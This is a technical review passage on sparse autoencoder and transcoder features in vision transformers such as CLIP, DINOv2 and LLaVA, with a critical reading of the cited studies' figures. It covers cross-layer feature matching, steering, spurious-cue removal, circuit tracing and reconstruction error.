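Of the two studies that match parts of ViT layers directly, by Vielhaben and colleagues and by Järve and colleagues, only the first reports a same-layer baseline. The 0.84 for repeated clusterings can't serve as a ceiling for SAE features because it comes from a different method and scale. For the same reason, the 0.542 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2 isn't a direct ceiling for rank correlations on ViT-Tiny. The baseline has to use the same model, SAE type, dictionary size and measure as the comparison between layers.

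Suppose 42% of features match between two seeds at one layer, and 30% match between that layer and a later one. Of the 70% that fail to match across layers, only 12 percentage points are evidence that features differ with depth, because 58% fail to match even between seeds at the same layer. Those 12 points might also come from feature splitting.

The fixed-SAE score of Järve and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it uses the same SAE at both points, so a second random start can't lower the score. The choice of features to follow still depends on that SAE's seed. It would be more reliable to train several SAEs at each layer, keep the features that reappear across seeds, and look for those features at other layers. Testing whether a matched earlier feature causes the later one requires an intervention.

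## Interventions at different layers

To intervene on a feature, researchers set its activation to a chosen value while the model runs, decode the changed activations, and run the remaining layers on the result. If the output changes, the feature's direction affects the model's behaviour. Researchers cannot establish this from top images or matched activation profiles.

### Steering CLIP towards a word

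Joseph and colleagues measured how precisely single features can steer CLIP ViT-B/32. They embedded 5,000 words with CLIP's text network and converted each image's similarities to these words into probabilities. They then set one feature to the same value $\alpha$ on every token and computed the probabilities again. If $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde P_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ before and after the change, the steerability of feature $f$ over $N$ images is

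$$S_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2 .$$

(The printed formula leaves out the sum over words, but the paper's explanation of the score requires it.)

If the original probabilities are spread thinly over the vocabulary, a feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that divides it evenly among five words scores 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.1, which corresponds to an even split among fewer than ten words.

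The score does not depend on what the words mean, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that promotes two synonyms equally. One feature in the study promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and similar words, so it was coherent but not concentrated on any one of them. The sum also includes decreases in a word's probability. If CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and steering spreads that probability over thousands of words, the decrease alone contributes 0.36, and the feature would count as steerable even though it promotes no word in particular.

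In CLIP's deeper layers, typically 10% to 15% of features are steerable. For a ReLU SAE at layer 11, the last of the 12 blocks, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11%) were steerable with $\alpha$ set to 150. About 100 of the steerable features moved nearly all the probability to a single word.

A similar share of the model's raw neurons was steerable, but they reached far fewer words. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons at layer 11, about 12,000 features reached about 550 words (11% of the vocabulary), and 190 neurons reached about 50 (1%). That is one word for every 22 features and one for every four neurons, so the SAE's advantage is that it provides many more directions to try. Any feature's direction is a combination of neurons, but without the SAE a researcher would not know which combinations to use.

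At layer 11, the algebra of the final projection predicts the effect of very strong steering. CLIP discards the patch tokens after this block, so only the change to the class token matters. As $\alpha$ grows, the feature's decoder direction $d$ dominates the class token, and the final normalisation removes its length. The output approaches

$$e \to \frac{1}{s(d)}\,M d + W\beta ,$$

where $s(d)$ is the standard deviation of the coordinates of $d$. This limit is the same for every image, which fits the researchers' observation that values above 150 produced no further change.

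The same limit applies at earlier layers. Attention and MLPs normalise their inputs, so their outputs stay bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes, while the steered direction keeps growing in the residual stream. Extreme steering at layer 3 would therefore mainly show the direction's direct effect on the output. A feature that works by influencing the next few blocks could look unsteerable. Whether an $\alpha$ of 150 is large enough to cause this depends on the size of the activations at each layer.

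### Removing an unwanted cue

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether removing features can stop CLIP from relying on cues that merely accompany the right answer. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify gender and the unwanted cue was blond hair. In Waterbirds, a set of images that combine birds and backgrounds from different photographs, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the unwanted cue was the water or land background.

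At each layer, the researchers set to zero the features whose average activation was higher on images with the cue than on images without it by at least a chosen threshold. They chose the threshold on validation images in two ways. In the strict version, they sought the highest overall accuracy and the highest accuracy in the worst-classified group. In the relaxed version, they allowed accuracy in other groups to drop by up to 4% in exchange for a larger gain in the worst one.

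The table gives the worst-group test accuracy for the best SAE at each layer. Without intervention, this accuracy was 77.8% on CelebA and 22.4% on Waterbirds.

| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 82.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 78.9% | 83.3% | 24.1% | 34.0% |
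| 4 | 80.0% | 80.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.7% | 36.6% |
| 6 | 80.0% | 81.1% | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| 7 | 81.1% | 84.4% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| 8 | 81.1% | 85.6% | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 9 | 79.4% | 86.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 83.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 22.4% | 23.8% |

The strict CelebA results only weakly support Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that steering works best in the middle layers. All the worst-group figures are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably has 180 images. If so, the model classifies six more of them correctly than the original does when steered at layer 7 or 8, and five more when steered at layer 11, at the end of the network.

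The relaxed CelebA results differ more across layers, but so do the results of different SAEs at the same layer. At layer 9, the ReLU SAE reached 86.7% and a TopK SAE with $K$ = 64 only 79.4%. Choosing the best of up to five SAEs at each layer by their results on the test images also tends to exaggerate the gains. Among the ReLU SAEs alone, layer 9 is still best, but layers 3 and 11 tie for second at 83.3%, so there is no clear peak in the middle layers.

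The evidence from Waterbirds is stronger. With the relaxed threshold, the ReLU SAEs do best at layers 3 to 7 and have almost no effect from layer 9 on. The gain at layer 5 is about 90 more correctly classified images in a group of about 640. Removing random features hardly changes the worst-group accuracy on either dataset, so the gains depend on which features are removed.

The researchers suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are easier to remove early, before the network mixes them with other information, while localised cues such as blond hair are easier to remove later. The results on the two datasets fit this explanation, but the datasets also differ in the task, the kind of image and the original model's accuracy. A better test would compare a diffuse cue and a localised one in the same photographs, such as the background and the colour of a bird's bill.

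The threshold could also contribute to the difference between layers. It never exceeded 1.0, whatever the size of the activations. If features at late layers have larger activations, even the highest threshold could select too many of them. Setting the threshold relative to the spread of each feature's activations would show whether late layers then do better.

Joseph and colleagues' third test, on misleading text, used only the last layer, so it gives no evidence about depth. CLIP may classify a photograph of a dog as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on it. To find the features responsible, the researchers compared images with and without added text, then included other features with similar decoder directions. Setting these 495 features, or 1% of the dictionary, to zero raised accuracy on three collections of such images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on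 ordinary ImageNet images fell by 0.7 percentage points. Last-layer features can thus separate written text from the rest of the image well enough to be useful, but those from an earlier layer might do better.

### Steering LLaVA through layer 22

The system that uses an image encoder can also determine where an SAE has to go. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues steer LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images. LLaVA takes CLIP's token vectors after layer 22, converts them into the kind of vectors its language model uses for words, and passes them to that model with the question.

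LLaVA takes its input from CLIP before the final block and projection, so changing their output cannot affect LLaVA's answer. This rules out intervening with an SAE on the post-projection output, however interpretable its features are. An SAE at an earlier layer could work, although any blocks between that layer and the one LLaVA uses would process its changes first.

Lim and colleagues count layers from 0 and name the same layer for their question-answering model, which also supports the guess that Pach and colleagues count from 0.

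For steering, the researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on two random token vectors per image, then set a feature to the same value on every token. They gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. Raising a pencil feature gradually turned the poem into one about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. As they lowered a knife feature on a photograph of a cutting board, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it still described the strawberries.

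To measure the effect, they asked LLaVA to describe an image in one word, with one feature at a time set to 100. They then computed the CLIP similarity between that word and the 16 images that activate the feature most strongly.

| Input | Features tested | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| White image | First 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet images | First 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

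For comparison, images and their correct ImageNet class names have an average similarity of 0.283, and random pairs have 0.185. The improvement on the white image, from 0.212 to 0.259, covers 48% of the range between these values, and the gain on ImageNet images covers 53%. The paper describes the white-image improvement as about 22% of the range, but 22% is the relative increase from 0.212 to 0.259.

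This is good evidence that the features can change what LLaVA describes. The result may not hold equally for the whole dictionary, because the first 1,000 features all belong to the smallest of the Matryoshka SAE's nested groups and are probably among the most general. The study also tests steering only at layer 22, so it gives no reason to prefer that layer when an application allows others.

### Tracing circuits through the residual stream

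Steering measures a feature's effect on the output but not on the features in between. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* links hand-annotated features into circuits that show how features in one layer contribute to features in the next.

The method estimates the importance of a link from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u') .$$

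Here $m$ is the score of the predicted class minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a roundness feature has activation 4 on an image and median activation 0. If raising it by 1 would raise an apple feature by 0.5, and raising the apple feature by 1 would raise $m$ by 0.3, the link's importance is 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. This product estimates how much $m$ would drop through this link if the roundness feature returned to its median, assuming that the effects are linear.

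To build a circuit, the researchers select the $k$ most important features in the last layer. They then work backward to the first layer, selecting in each layer the $k$ features with the strongest total links to those already chosen. They average each feature's activation over all tokens, which makes the calculation fast and the circuit small but removes information about where in the image a feature is active.

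In the circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the supervised ViT has features for green in layers 0 to 5, a round shape in layer 6 and round fruit in layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and persists to the last layer. Many of the strongest links join features with similar decoder directions, so some matches between neighbouring layers reflect one feature passing through the residual stream. Other links combine different features. For instance, a curve detector in layer 2 gets its input from line detectors in layer 1, which depend on features for colour contrast.

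The researchers check the circuits with three measures.

- Faithfulness measures how much of the class score the circuit reproduces by itself. If the score is 10 for the full model, 2 with every feature at its median and 9 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%.
- Completeness measures how much of the score remains after the circuit's features return to their medians. A lower value is better, so the paper reports 1 minus completeness.
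- Causality measures how much the circuit's later features weaken when the researchers remove its features in an earlier layer.

On 1,500 ImageNet images, circuits of SAE features were much more faithful than random ones or circuits of neurons.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, selected by links to all later features | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
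| Features, selected by links to the circuit | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons, with both improvements | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The correction reduces noise in the gradients and accounts for most of the improvement. A circuit can therefore be poor because its links were estimated badly, even if the features are good. Each figure is an average over circuits of different sizes, so a circuit of a few features may not recover 94.1% of the score.

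Completeness is less informative because removing random circuits already gives 78% to 90% on the reported measure, compared with at least 99.6% for the final method's circuits in all three models. Causality bears most directly on whether one feature produces another. On this measure, the final method reaches about 54% in each model, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The selected links are clearly better than chance, but a large part of the later features' activation must come from elsewhere.

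A faithful circuit can also contain parts that nobody can interpret, because the method treats the SAE's reconstruction error at each layer as a possible part of the circuit. For example, the circuit for a feature that fires on the left side of objects includes the error at layer 2.

One practical test supports the links. The "freight car" feature in the supervised ViT's last annotated layer depends on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars but does not make something a freight car. The researchers found similar unwanted features for seven ImageNet classes, using one image's circuit per class. Removing these features made the model better at telling true members of a class from images with only the unwanted cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

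### Replacing MLPs with cross-layer transcoders

The circuits don't show which attention or MLP block carries a link. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* concentrates on the MLPs and leaves attention unchanged. If $z_i$ is the sparse feature vector computed from the MLP input at layer $i$, the predicted MLP output at layer $j$ is

$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i\to j} .$$

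The researchers trained these transcoders on CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, using three image collections, an expansion factor of 16 and, in the TopK versions, 128 active features per token. They then replaced the outputs of consecutive MLPs with the transcoders' predictions and measured how accurately CLIP still matched images to class names. The results below are for a TopK transcoder on 100 ImageNet classes, with blocks numbered from 0.

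| Model | Tokens replaced | Original | Layers 10–11 | Layers 7–11 | Layers 3–11 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Class token | 80.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | All tokens | 80.4% | 80.6% | 80.4% | 75.4% | 68.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class token | 84.3% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | All tokens | 84.3% | 84.4% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 80.9% |

Replacing the class token's MLP outputs barely lowers accuracy at any depth. Most of the loss comes from replacing the patch tokens' outputs in early layers. The transcoders learned from the original model's activations, but during replacement each one receives inputs that the previous ones have distorted, so an early error can grow through the rest of the network. Replacing only the patch tokens' output at layer 11 did not change accuracy on CIFAR-100, another image collection, in either model, which is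 expected because CLIP never uses that output.

Many predictions can change even when accuracy barely does. On CIFAR-100, replacing the class token's MLP outputs at all layers of ViT-B/32 changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points but altered 10.4% of the predictions. Replacing the patch tokens' outputs at layers 7 to 11 altered 15.0%, again with almost no change in accuracy. The class token may depend little on some of its MLPs, so measuring accuracy with these outputs fixed at their averages would help show how much the transcoder contributes.

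Because the total is a sum over layers, the researchers can give each layer a share of the credit for a prediction. They take the dot product of each layer's contribution with the total and divide it by the total's squared length. If two layers contribute (3, 1) and (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), and their shares are 12/16 and 4/16, or 75% and 25%.

For patch tokens, features from the same layer account for most of an MLP's output. For the class token, contributions are spread over many layers, and several early layers contribute at least as much to the last MLP's output as the last layer's own features do. The researchers interpret this as the class token gathering information throughout the network.

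These shares describe only the last MLP's output, which is one of the 24 additions that make up the class token's final state in these 12-block models. If much of that output is the same for every image, part of the early layers' share may come from supplying this constant part rather than image content. Early features can supply it because the early class token varies little between images. Subtracting the average output before computing the shares would separate the constant part from the information about the image.

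One test of the shares removed contributions to the last MLP's output in ViT-B/32. On the ImageNet classes, removing the highest-ranked layer's contribution lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers left it at 80.6%. On CIFAR-100, however, keeping only the top four lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 60.0%, nearly as low as the 59.7% from removing the top one. A few layers therefore seem to be enough for some sets of images but not for others. Removing a random layer's contribution of similar length would show how much of the ImageNet drop is due to the ranking.

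### Why effects are hard to compare between layers

A steering value that is an ordinary activation at one layer can be impossible at another. Joseph and colleagues suggest this may be why some features have diffuse effects at a value of 150. Pach and colleagues set features to 100 on every token. For a pencil feature, this is like giving LLaVA an image in which every patch shows a pencil. They also use negative values, which the SAE's encoder cannot produce. Setting a feature to zero or to its median is usually a milder change. Steering with an extreme value shows how the direction can affect the model, but the feature may not have that effect on real images.

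Reconstruction error can also be mistaken for an effect of the feature. If a researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the output may change even when the feature keeps its original value. The alternative is to add only the intended change to the original activation $x$:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_j)\,d_j .$$

This keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The harm from an SAE's or transcoder's reconstruction error depends on the layer as well as the size of the error. In Joseph and colleagues' tests on CLIP, an SAE for the layer 1 MLP output captured 81.7% of the variance, but using its reconstruction raised the model's loss from 3.41 to 4.52. An SAE for the layer 5 MLP output captured only 76.8% but raised the loss only to 3.47. Setting the MLP output to zero raised the loss to 16.3 at layer 1 and to 5.1 at layer 5, so the model depends much more on the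 earlier output. Similarly, the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs of ViT-B/32 worst around layers 7 to 9 on CIFAR-100, but replacing the MLPs from layer 7 on did not reduce the model's accuracy.

Joseph and colleagues' corresponding test on the residual stream is too insensitive to compare layers. Their TopK SAEs with $K$ = 64 left between 17% and 32% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, but the loss was 6.762 in every case, barely below the 6.908 expected from guessing among 1,000 options. The calculation probably left out the large factor by which CLIP multiplies similarities before turning them into probabilities.

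A change made at an early layer also passes through more blocks, and these may amplify it or restore a removed cue from other features that carry the same information. A weak effect is therefore poor evidence that a feature is unimportant at that layer.

Adding a random vector of the same length as the feature intervention at each layer would show how sensitive the model is to any change there. Setting each feature to its own highest activation on real images, instead of using the same fixed value everywhere, would keep the input to later layers closer to what they normally receive.
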